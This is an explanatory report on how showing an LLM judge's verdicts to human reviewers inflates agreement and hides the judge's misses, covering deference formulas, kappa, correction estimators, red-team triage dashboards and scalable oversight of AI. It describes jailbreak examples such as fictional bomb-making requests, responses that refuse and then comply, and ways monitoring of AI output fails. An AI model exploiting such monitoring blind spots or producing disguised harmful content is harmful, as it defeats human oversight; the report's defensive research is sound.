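Suppose an LLM judge agrees on 70% of conversations with reviewers who can't see its verdicts. A second group of reviewers can see them. On half of the conversations, these reviewers adopt the verdict whatever their own reading would have been, and on the other half they decide as they would have alone. Agreement is 100% on the first half and 70% on the second, or 85% overall. In general, if a is the agreement with blind reviewers and d is the deference rate, the share of items on which reviewers adopt the verdict regardless, then:

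observed agreement = d + (1 − d) × a

Disagreements have fallen from 30% of conversations to 15%. When reviewers defer to the judge at rate d, a share d of their disagreements with it is hidden, including those about harms that the judge missed in red-team results (the output of adversarial tests).

A team with labels from both groups can work out d by rearranging the formula:

d = (observed agreement − a) / (1 − a)

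The analysts of Missouri school plans agreed with the LLM 54.6% of the time without suggestions and 73.4% with them, which gives a deference rate of 0.41. The Turbo parser scored 82.3% against human labels and 89.2% against its own corrected output, which gives 0.39. The analysts' agreement rose 19 points and the parser's score only 7, but the parser's score had much less room to rise.

The two groups need a fairly large number of comparable conversations, ideally assigned at random. With 500 labels in each group, a measured d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.62.

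The model assumes that people defer equally often to right and wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues' experiment on tutors' praise allows a rough check of this assumption. When GPT-4's label was wrong, agreement with it rose from 53% to 71% once people could see it, so d was about 0.38. When the label was right, agreement rose from 76% to 83%, so d was about 0.29. People who used the labels well would have deferred more often to right labels than to wrong ones.

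The model is too simple in other ways. Reviewers may defer more on routine conversations than on alarming ones, so a single rate can hide large differences. The formula also counts reviewers as deferring if the verdict made them reread a conversation and change their minds. It doesn't suit severity ratings, which can move partway toward a score. And if a verdict makes reviewers suspicious, agreement can fall, making d negative.

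### Majority votes

Many teams have three people label each item and take the majority answer, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. Suppose three reviewers and a judge each label conversations "safe" or "unsafe", and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the reviewers work blind, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose the reviewers see the judge's verdict and defer to it half the time. When the judge is right, each reviewer is right 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), and the majority is right 97.2% of the time. When the judge is wrong, each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, and the majority 35.2%. The judge is right on 80% of conversations, so the majority is right on 84.8% overall.

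| Measure | Blind reviewers | Reviewers who see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two reviewers agree with each other | 68% | 76% |
| All three agree | 52% | 64% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Judge agrees with the majority | 73.8% | 90.7% |

A manager would see no change in individual accuracy and an improvement in agreement. The judge, which is right 80% of the time, would seem to be right 91% of the time. The same mechanism helps explain why GPT-4's F1 score rose when annotators had seen its suggestions.

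Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Most reviewers are wrong when the judge is wrong, so a very large panel would nearly always side with the judge and be right about 80% of the time. With these figures, this happens at any deference rate above 0.375.

Real reviewers' errors are not independent even when they work blind, because some conversations are hard for everyone, so the blind majority would be right less than 89.6% of the time. If reviewers also tend to defer on the same hard conversations, the anchored majority would do worse as well. The example also assumes the judge and the reviewers are equally accurate. If the judge were right more than about 88% of the time, the anchored majority would be more accurate than the blind one and the team would make better decisions, but its labels would still be a poor test of the judge.

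These figures are a reason to distrust agreement between annotators as a measure of label quality. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their agreement. Beck and colleagues say that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-annotation often rely on agreement to measure quality.

A second model isn't an independent check either if it sees the first model's label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 relabeled 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabeled while screening messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label 66% of the time without seeing the classifier's label and 82% after seeing it.

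### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when people label nearly everything "safe":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the judge and the reviewers each label 10% of conversations "unsafe". By chance, their labels would both be "unsafe" on 1% of conversations and "safe" on 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

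If the reviewers then see the verdicts and defer at a rate of 0.5, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.72. Kappa corrects for agreement due to chance but not for agreement due to copying. When the judge and the reviewers use each label equally often, deference raises kappa by the same formula as raw agreement, with the blind kappa in place of a.

The four policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study happened to show the same rise when they saw GPT-4's topic suggestions. That rise implies a deference rate of about 0.5, if the experts and GPT-4 used the topics about equally often.

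### Discrimination and threshold

A displayed score may help reviewers tell violations from harmless conversations, or it may just make them readier to say "unsafe". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting blips on radar, separates the two. It uses the hit rate (the share of violations that reviewers label "unsafe") and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless conversations that they label "unsafe"):

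discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. (Textbooks write discrimination as d′, which is unrelated to the deference rate.) Suppose showing reviewers the score raises their hit rate from 70% to 84%.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
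| Score lowers the threshold | 84% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Score improves discrimination | 84% | 20% | 1.8 |

Showing reviewers a score may help them catch more violations by making them better at telling violations from acceptable content, or only by lowering their threshold for flagging. A team that counted only the violations its reviewers caught would think the score helped equally in both cases. If the score only lowered the threshold, the team could have had the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter.

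*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes an experiment in which certified airport screeners and novices searched X-ray images of bags with and without an automated aid. The aid improved novices' detection but had no detectable effect on the professionals'. It also shifted participants' threshold for reporting a threat, with no sign that the shift differed between the groups. The professionals may therefore have changed how often they raised an alarm without getting better at finding threats.

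*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to advice, counting accepted good advice as a hit and accepted bad advice as a false alarm. In the majority-vote example, each reviewer without advice would have been wrong where the judge was right on 16% of conversations, and the reverse on another 16%. A reviewer who accepts half of the advice in both cases gains 8 percentage points and loses 8, staying at 80% accuracy. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad would be right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three blind reviewers.

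All of these rates depend on an answer key made from blind labels. Otherwise, copying will look like good discrimination.

### Correcting the judge's labels with a human sample

People can't label every conversation, so a team may want to combine the judge's labels on a large set with human labels on a small one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to do this. For the share of conversations that break the rules, the estimate is:

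estimate = judge's share in the full set − (judge's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

The part in brackets, which the researchers call the rectifier, measures how far the judge's labels are off on average. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of (judge's label − human label) / n + variance of judge's labels / N)

Here n is the size of the human sample, N is the size of the full set, and each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

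Suppose the judge flags 36% of 100,000 queued conversations. Reviewers label a random 500 without seeing its verdicts. In this sample, the judge flags 180 and the reviewers flag 150. The judge alone flags 40, and the reviewers alone flag 10. The rectifier is the gap between the two rates in the sample, which is 6 points. Subtracting it from 36% gives an estimate of 30%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 4.0 points.

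If the reviewers saw the verdicts and deferred at a rate of 0.5, only 25 disagreements would remain. The rectifier would shrink to 3 points, and the estimate would be 33% with a margin of 2.0 points. The interval would run from 31% to 35%, which excludes the 30% that blind reviewers would have found. Anchoring would move the estimate toward the judge's and make it look more precise, because the margin depends on how much the reviewers and the judge disagree.

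Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and its specificity (here, the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged):

estimate = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

They show that it remains unbiased when violations are more or less common in the full set than in the human sample, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But it is no less vulnerable to anchoring. In the example, blind labels give the judge a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%, and the estimate is 30%. Anchored labels raise the sensitivity to 97% and the specificity to 94%, and the estimate is again 33%.

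*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is unbiased at any sample size. The proof and both methods take the human label as the truth, so neither method can remove an error that the judge and the human labels share.

### Choosing a blind sample

A blind sample can be quite small. If a team expects its reviewers to agree with the judge on about 80% of conversations and wants a 95% margin of 5 points, it needs:

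n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

This assumes a simple random sample. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 984.

When violations are rare, a random sample of 246 conversations is too small to estimate how many the judge misses. If 1% of conversations break the rules, the sample will include only two or three violations. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points, the team would need 246 violations, and so about 24,600 random conversations.

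The team can reduce that number by sampling some conversations more heavily. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method in which people are more likely to label the conversations on which the model is less confident. The estimate then weights each labeled conversation by its recorded chance of selection, so one with a 10% chance counts as ten and one with a 50% chance counts as two. The estimate remains unbiased even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, provided every conversation has some chance of selection. The method uses confidence only to choose which conversations people label, so reviewers never need to see it.

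### Planted errors

A team can also measure over-reliance by planting errors. It takes conversations whose correct label it already knows, attaches a wrong verdict to some, mixes them all into the review queue, and counts how many of the wrong verdicts reviewers correct. The team has to make sure the resulting labels don't affect real users' accounts.

Survey researchers have long known that people miss many errors in dependent verification, where checkers can see the original work. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that people checking how others had coded survey answers missed at least half of the errors, and that people checking lists of housing added only 81% of the missing homes. Hiding the original work from checkers reduces this problem, but it costs more and produces errors of its own.

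To find out how many of the misses came from the wrong verdicts, the team can give the same conversations to other reviewers who can't see the verdicts.

The planted errors should also resemble the judge's real ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1 had a deference rate of 0.46 for the older classifier's real mistakes. The researchers also attached randomly chosen wrong labels to 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. Agreement with those labels rose only from 11% to 19%, a deference rate of 0.08. The two sets of messages were different and the reviewer was a model, but people in the emissions experiment also caught far more swapped digits than misapplied reporting rules. A team that flips verdicts at random could therefore greatly overestimate how alert its reviewers are, and would do better to reuse the judge's actual mistakes.

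### Randomly hidden scores

If the tool hides the score on a random share of conversations, the team gets a steady supply of blind labels. It can also calculate the deference rate, because the same reviewers label conversations from the same queue both with and without the score.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) tested a similar idea in simulations based on hospital records. Their models predicted the results of laboratory tests, and an alert advised doctors to skip a test whose result was nearly certain. A skipped test has no result, so the models could be checked only on the hard cases, which made them look up to 20% worse than they were. The researchers recovered the models' true performance by withholding some alerts at random and giving the results from those cases more weight. When they withheld 5% of alerts,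 for example, they gave each result from a withheld alert a weight of 20.

Anchoring usually makes a judge look better than it is, but the same remedy works. A tool might hide the verdict on 20% of the conversations that would get a red badge and 5% of the rest. Each blind label would then stand for 5 conversations in the first group or 20 in the second. The team should use only these labels to measure the judge, because mixing in the anchored ones would bring the bias back.

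Reviewers will notice when the score is missing and may read those conversations more carefully. This would make the blind labels better than the reviewers' usual unaided work, so the comparison would measure the effects of both the extra care and the score.

### Retraining on anchored labels

Teams often train the next classifier on reviewers' labels, which can pass on the current classifier's mistakes. In the simplest case, the mistakes fade. Suppose the classifier flags 36% of conversations, reviewers who can't see its scores would flag 30%, and reviewers who can see them defer to the classifier in half of cases. The reviewers' labels then flag 33%. If a new classifier learns those labels perfectly and reviewers defer to it equally often, the next labels flag 31.5%. The excess over 30% halves each round because reviewers still decide half of the cases themselves, but it would not shrink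 if they always deferred.

Simulations have given worse results. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays to train models that predicted death. (This is not the group behind the crisis-hotline experiment.) When a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation recorded one with a fixed probability, which represented clinicians' trust in the model and works like a deference rate. With full trust, the false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising as the researchers updated the model. Less trust slowed the rise.

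The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable throughout. It reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and that ranking hardly changed even as the model labeled more and more survivors as deaths.

The simulation is harsher than the simple case in two ways, which probably explain the difference. Only false alarms could change the records, so no errors in the other direction offset them. Each model also made new mistakes, which entered the next batch of training data.

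A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared tightening the model's cutoff with correcting a random half of its false alarms. Each method halved the number of errors that reached the training data, but the corrections protected later models better. This suggests that safety reviewers who catch half of a judge's false alarms do more good than a stricter cutoff that prevents the same number. The researchers also warn that a silent trial, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its output, can't reveal this feedback problem because the model's errors aren't yet reaching the training data.

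Overall accuracy can improve while a bias grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment in which image classifiers labeled part of their own future training data. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, and the classifiers became more accurate. They also became more likely to label images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when classifiers supplied 80% of the new labels than when they supplied 50%. A safety classifier could likewise improve on most conversations while becoming more likely to treat a particular dialect as threatening.

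To avoid such a loop, a team can train the next model only on blind labels. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this kind of approach for medical risk scores. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women become ill, and a model trained on the results would underestimate their risk. Under the proposal, a random group of patients gets no score, and the next model is trained on them.

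Those patients lose the benefit of the score, but too small a group would produce a poor model for everyone else. The researchers argue that the loss is usually justified, and they prove that under certain assumptions it can grow more slowly than the population. With eight times as many patients, the total loss would be about four times as large. In safety review the loss can be smaller still, because reviewers can see the score after recording a blind label.

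## Dashboards for sorting red-team results

In red-teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find out how it can go wrong. A large test produces more transcripts than a team can read, so an LLM judge often picks out the ones that look harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and a reviewer's most valuable find is a harmful response that the judge labeled "safe". If the screen displays that label, reviewers will anchor on it and miss some of the mistakes they are there to catch.

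### From attack to verdict

Red-team triage usually has four steps:

1. A person or program writes adversarial prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions disguised as fiction, and records the system's responses.
2. An LLM judge reads each transcript and gives it a score or verdict, often with an explanation.
3. A dashboard lists the transcripts, which the team can sort, filter or color by score.
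4. People open some of the transcripts and confirm or overturn the verdict.

The team passes confirmed failures to the people who can fix them. It may also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful response.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-team datasets. One had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many to pay people to read. Another said that human evaluators were too hard to recruit even for the final step alone.

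Most participants trusted human judgment more than an LLM's, but only eight reported using human judgment. One of the eight read samples to get a sense of how the model behaved. Another paid online workers to check whether an automatic classifier's labels were accurate enough to trust. A third participant used a machine first, then rules, and finally "human eyes". The researchers don't report whether any of these people saw the machine's labels while they judged. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews may not reflect practice at AI companies.

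Participants also described responses that are hard to judge. Some begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content, and others give fictional bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work. A reviewer who sees "safe" above a response that opens with a refusal has little reason to read to the end.

One participant said that automated judges get little testing and wanted teams to check a judge on the task at hand before relying on it. Another had found that StrongREJECT, an automated judge of jailbreaks, could give the same prompt different scores on different runs.

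### What reviewers see by default

Public evaluation tools tend to put the judge's score close to the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* documents the viewer for Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool. The viewer's main screen lists the test samples with their scores, and people click on a sample to read its messages. They can filter or sort the list by score, though the default order doesn't depend on it. Someone who starts from this list has usually seen a sample's score before reading the conversation.

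Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a related tool that uses language models to scan thousands of transcripts. Clicking a result brings up the model's explanation, with links to the messages it refers to. The links save time in a long transcript, but they also take the reviewer straight to the evidence for the model's answer.

Other tools mix scores and content more closely. The conversation view in Braintrust's *Human review* displays scores and messages together in chronological order. Datadog's *Annotation Queues* shows reviewers the automated evaluation results along with the record of what the system did. Arklex uses a spreadsheet in which each cell shows the judge's score beside any human score. Arize's *Annotation queues* colors scores according to whether high values are good or bad.

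These tools serve many kinds of evaluation, and an AI company's internal red-team dashboard may look different. But teams also use them to check an LLM judge, and showing reviewers its scores is most harmful there. Datadog lists validating a judge's accuracy among the uses of its queues. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* recommends measuring how well the judge agrees with reviewers and then calibrating it against their labels. Langfuse (2025) also describes badges that rate how closely two sets of scores match, with "Very Strong" for correlations above 0.9. If reviewers could see the judge's scores, such a badge would partly measure how often reviewers copied those scores.

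Some tools guard against anchoring on other reviewers' answers. The "blind reviews" setting in Braintrust's *Multiple reviewers* permanently hides colleagues' scores and comments. Arklex also hides reviewers' scores from one another, which its documentation says "prevents anchoring bias". But every Arklex reviewer still sees the judge's score, and if they all copy it, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

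### Blinding in judge validation

A search found no experiment that showed an automated judge's scores to some red-team reviewers and hid them from others. The size of the anchoring effect in red-team triage is therefore inferred from studies of content moderation, annotation and medicine. The closest experiment, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a language model as the reviewer.

Researchers do sometimes hide the judge's labels when they test a judge against people. Four recent papers report doing so:

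- *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests harmful requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two.
- Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, study when models refuse, comply or do something in between.
- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, test AI agents that investigate hacked computers.
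- Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, test advice on social customs in 75 countries.

| What the judge graded | Blind human check | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | One annotator, 185 responses | Kappa 0.86 on whether the response gave harmful help |
| Refusals and alternatives to refusal | One rater, 105 responses | 69%, kappa 0.56 |
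| Investigations of hacked computers | One expert, 60 criteria applied to 10 attempts each | Kappa 0.94, counting large differences more heavily |
| Advice on social customs | Three annotators, 65 responses | 86% and 87% for two judges, kappa 0.72 and 0.73 |

None of these papers measures anchoring, because no one saw the judge's answers while labeling. They show that blinding labelers is practical, at least for samples of this size, and that a judge can score well against human labels that its answers didn't influence.

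Hiding the judge's labels from the rater can also expose a weakness in the judge. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's check, the judge's label matched the rater's on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help, which means limiting the harmful part of a request and offering an alternative. The judge had labeled most of the other 22 as compliance, which a red team might count as successful attacks. If the rater had seen the judge's labels and deferred to them in half of those 22 cases, about 16 of the 27 would have matched, leaving half as many mismatches.

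When Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements, they found that both the rater and the judge had sometimes misapplied the rules. Part of the difficulty was that the screen also hid the user's request, because the judge hadn't seen it. The request would have helped to settle three of the safe-help disagreements. Arif and colleagues gave their annotators the question and background that the judges had, and hid only the judges' labels, the test condition and the model's name. This works better for red-team review, because the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

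Other papers are less clear about what the annotators saw. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge against one expert's labels for 320 responses. A second expert then labeled 100 of the same responses. The validation section says that the second expert saw neither the first expert's labels nor the judge's, but it doesn't say whether the first expert saw the judge's labels. The judge agreed with the first expert on 82% of labels, while the second expert agreed with the first on 77.5%. Anchoring could explain the judge's higher agreement, but the judge may also apply the rules more consistently than people do.

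*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a similar comparison in support of its LLM judges. The panel of judges agreed with each of two annotators (kappa 0.71 and 0.81) at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.68). This is good evidence for the judges only if the annotators hadn't seen the judges' scores. In the earlier example, three reviewers deferred to a judge half the time. Each would agree with the judge on 84% of conversations and with another reviewer on only 76%, even though the judge was no more accurate than they were. If the reviewers hadn't seen the judge's scores, both figures would be 68%.

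High agreement between judges and humans on jailbreaks needs the same caution. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and human annotators on whether responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi were safe. If annotators could see a judge's scores and deferred to them half the time, a kappa that would be about 0.68 with the scores hidden would rise to 0.84. Papers that validate a judge should therefore report what annotators could see while labeling.

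Earlier labels can anchor models as well as people, so hiding them from human reviewers isn't enough if other models see them. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge labeled each response three times. In about a quarter of cases, the labels conflicted or were too uncertain, and a panel of models decided after seeing them. A dashboard that reports the panel's verdict as a second opinion may therefore overstate how independent the check was.

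### Estimating the miss rate

Suppose a red-team test produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 are harmful. The judge flags 160 of the harmful ones and misses 40, so its true miss rate is 20%. It also flags 490 harmless transcripts, so it flags 650 in all and labels the other 9,350 "safe".

The team doesn't know the true miss rate, so it has reviewers read everything and calculates:

estimated miss rate = harmful transcripts found among those labeled "safe" / all harmful transcripts found

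Assume for now that reviewers confirm all 160 of the judge's correct flags and produce no false positives. Without seeing the judge's labels, they find 80% of the harms the judge missed. Reviewers who see "safe" and defer to it half the time find only 40%.

| | Blind reviewers | Reviewers who see "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms they find | 32 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| All harmful transcripts found | 192 | 176 |
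| Estimated miss rate | 16.7% | 9.1% |

Even the blind estimate is too low, because it leaves out harms that both the judge and the reviewers miss. But the anchored estimate is less than half the true rate, and a team with a 10% limit would approve the judge based on it.

The result doesn't depend much on the first assumption. If blind reviewers also overlooked 20% of the harms that the judge had flagged, they would find 128 of those and 32 of the harms it had missed, and their estimate would be exactly 20%. Reviewers who saw the verdicts would find 144 and 16, and their estimate would be 10%.

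The second assumption matters far more because harmful transcripts are rare. Among the transcripts labeled "safe", 9,310 are harmless. If blind reviewers wrongly call just 1% of these harmful, they add 93 false discoveries to the 32 real ones, raising the estimated miss rate to 44%. Reviewers who see the verdicts on screen would defer to them and make about half as many discoveries, both false and real, giving an estimate of 28%. That is closer to the truth, but only because the error from deference partly offsets the error from false discoveries.

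Showing the verdict is a poor fix because it also removes real discoveries. The team can instead have a second person read the 125 disputed transcripts, which takes about six hours at three minutes each. It should mix them with other transcripts and hide the earlier labels, so the second reader doesn't know which ones a colleague called harmful.

### Transcripts that nobody opens

Few teams could have people read all 10,000 transcripts, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. Reading only the 650 flagged transcripts would take 32.5 hours. Practical guides such as hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* advise teams to show reviewers the items flagged by automated evaluators first.

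A team that reads only the flagged transcripts will find none of the 40 harms that the judge missed. It can still correct the attack success rate, which is actually 2% but 6.5% according to the judge's flags. Suppose reviewers who can't see the judge's verdicts confirm the 160 correct flags and overturn 90% of the 490 wrong ones. They would count 209 successful attacks, or 2.1%. If they could see the verdicts and deferred to them half the time, they would count about 430, or 4.3%, which is more than twice the true rate.

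The blind figure of 2.1% is close to the true rate partly by luck, because the 49 wrong flags that remain roughly offset the 40 harms that nobody read. A team could therefore report nearly the right rate while knowing nothing about a whole type of attack.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but finding no harms there is weak evidence that the judge missed none. A sample of 500 takes another 25 hours to review and contains about two of the missed harms. Blind reviewers who catch 80% of the harms they read have a 17% chance of finding none. If the screen shows the word "safe" and the deference rate is 0.5, that chance rises to 42%.

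As with unflagged mammograms, reviewers would also have good reason to trust the "safe" label, which is right 99.6% of the time here.

The team can find more of the missed harms by sampling heavily just below the judge's cutoff. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed harms are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, and the other 10 are scattered among the remaining 8,350. If the team reads 400 transcripts from the first group and 100 from the second, it can expect to find about 12 missed harms, compared with about two in a random sample of 500. To estimate the total, the team then weights each transcript from the first group by 2.5 and each from the second by 83.5.

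The large weight makes the estimate unstable. In about 10 out of 11 tests, blind reviewers would find no harms in the second group, and the team would estimate that the judge had missed around 24 harms. When reviewers did find one, the estimate would jump past 100. Sampling near the cutoff is a good way to collect examples of the judge's mistakes, but the team would learn little from it about harms that the judge scores as clearly safe, which may include the most unusual attacks.

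*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* also includes extra unsafe responses in its human check, so that the annotator would see enough of them to test the judge. A team that copies this approach but uses the judge's verdicts to choose the extra cases will add harms that the judge flagged and hardly any that it missed.

### Routing by score with the score hidden

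A team can use the judge's scores to decide what people read without showing them during the review. For the test above, the process might work like this:

1. The judge scores all 10,000 transcripts, and the tool stores the scores where reviewers can't open them.
2. The tool puts the 650 flagged transcripts and 500 unflagged ones into a single queue and shuffles them.
3. Reviewers see the full conversation, including the attacker's prompts, but no score, color or explanation from the judge.
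4. They record whether the response is harmful and how severe it is, and the tool locks the answer.
5. The tool compares the answer with the judge's verdict and sends disagreements to a second blind reader.
6. The team weights the unflagged transcripts by their chance of selection when it estimates the miss rate.

Reviewers will know that the queue contains more harm than a random sample would, but they can't tell which transcripts the judge flagged. Very urgent cases, such as a response that seems to give working instructions for a weapon, may need to be reviewed before the shuffled queue. The team can put them in an early batch with some low-scoring transcripts mixed in, so that reviewers can't assume the judge flagged everything in the batch.

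The main drawback is the extra time, since reading the whole queue takes 57.5 hours, compared with 32.5 for the flagged transcripts alone, not counting second readings. Reviewers also lose the links to relevant messages, which could matter a great deal when an AI agent's transcript runs to hundreds of steps. The tool could highlight passages in every transcript without giving a verdict, but reviewers might still infer one from the choice of passages.

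Existing software may need changes too. UK AISI's *Task Views* explains how to choose the columns and default order of Inspect's sample list. A team could use this to leave out the score column, but it would also have to keep reviewers away from the tab that explains each score. Hiding scores from the default screen may not be enough. Braintrust lets teams limit who sees a human review score, but warns that any reviewer can reveal hidden scores with a "Show all scores" toggle.

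### The case for showing scores

When a team has far more transcripts than it can read, showing reviewers the score on flagged ones may help them find more harm. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours and take three minutes to read each transcript blind. If they read all 650 flagged transcripts this way, they have time for only 150 unflagged ones, where they can expect to find 0.5 missed harms. If seeing the judge's score and explanation cuts the time for a flagged transcript to one minute, they can read about 580 unflagged transcripts and expect to find two.

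That time saving is an assumption. GPT-4's suggestions more than doubled the reading speed of the four policy experts, but they saved no time for the online workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Some of the speedup may come from reviewers checking less carefully.

Less careful checking does limited harm if the team mainly wants examples of failures to fix. An engineer can start with a few confirmed cases of each attack, and will probably notice a wrong flag when trying to reproduce the problem. A harmful transcript that a reviewer wrongly clears because of a "safe" label does not get this second check. The argument for showing scores is therefore much stronger for flagged transcripts than for unflagged ones.

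If a team shows scores only on flagged transcripts, however, reviewers can infer from a missing score that the judge rated the transcript safe. To prevent this, the tool can hide the scores on a random 150 of the flagged transcripts and mix those with the unflagged ones. Reviewers then have time for about 480 unflagged transcripts, so the judge flagged roughly a quarter of the transcripts without a visible score. The team can also use the blind labels on those 150 to estimate how many of the judge's flags are wrong. The tool should record with every label whether the score was visible, so that the team can exclude the anchored labels when it evaluates the judge.

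## Oversight that depends on independent human judgment

People oversee AI systems partly by judging their output, which keeps getting longer and harder to check. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, gives people AI help with this job. A model might look up evidence, point out flaws in an answer or argue against another model while a person judges. This help often reveals the AI's verdict, and a reviewer who accepts that verdict also accepts any mistakes in it. Human judgment matters most when the AI is wrong, but in several recent experiments AI help made people less accurate in those cases, though it made them more accurate when the AI was right.

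### Errors that differ

Someone who makes the same mistakes as a model can't correct them, however accurate both are. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much people and models could gain from each other. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, on tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan by an AI agent or a lie by a chatbot.

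The researchers call the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong the "opportunity". A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either side had it, would score:

best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. People were right on 12.7% of the items where Sonnet was wrong, counted as a share of all items, so a perfect referee choosing between the two answers would have been right on 78.0%. If Sonnet's mistakes had been unrelated to people's, people would have got 62.5% of the items Sonnet missed right, and the referee could have reached 87%. They actually got 36.7% of those items right, because items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

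Even so, people differed from the models more than the models differed from each other. The correlation between errors, which is 1 when two judges fail on exactly the same items, was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports a wider gap for detecting AI-made images in legal evidence. Four models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, but at 0.26 to 0.34 with people's.

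It seems hard to make a model's errors differ from people's on request. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to do this in forecasting and in predicting survey experiment results, such as by asking the model to reason against the human view. The model's errors stayed positively correlated with people's in all but one case.

### Sending uncertain items to people

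A real team can't always tell whether the human or the AI is right, but it can use the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to take. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three specially trained raters had labeled every sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct.

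The AI rater was a version of Gemini that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, so it could range from 0.5 to 1. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for online workers doing their own research.

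On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%. The majority answer of unaided workers was right on 71.3% of these. Using people's answers for the 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain depends on two things:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. This was routing with the score hidden, since the workers judged without seeing the AI's output.

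Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the 0.62 cutoff and to measure the gain, so they may have slightly overstated the gain. Other cutoffs below 0.74 also produced gains, however, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 0.62.

### Nine kinds of help compared

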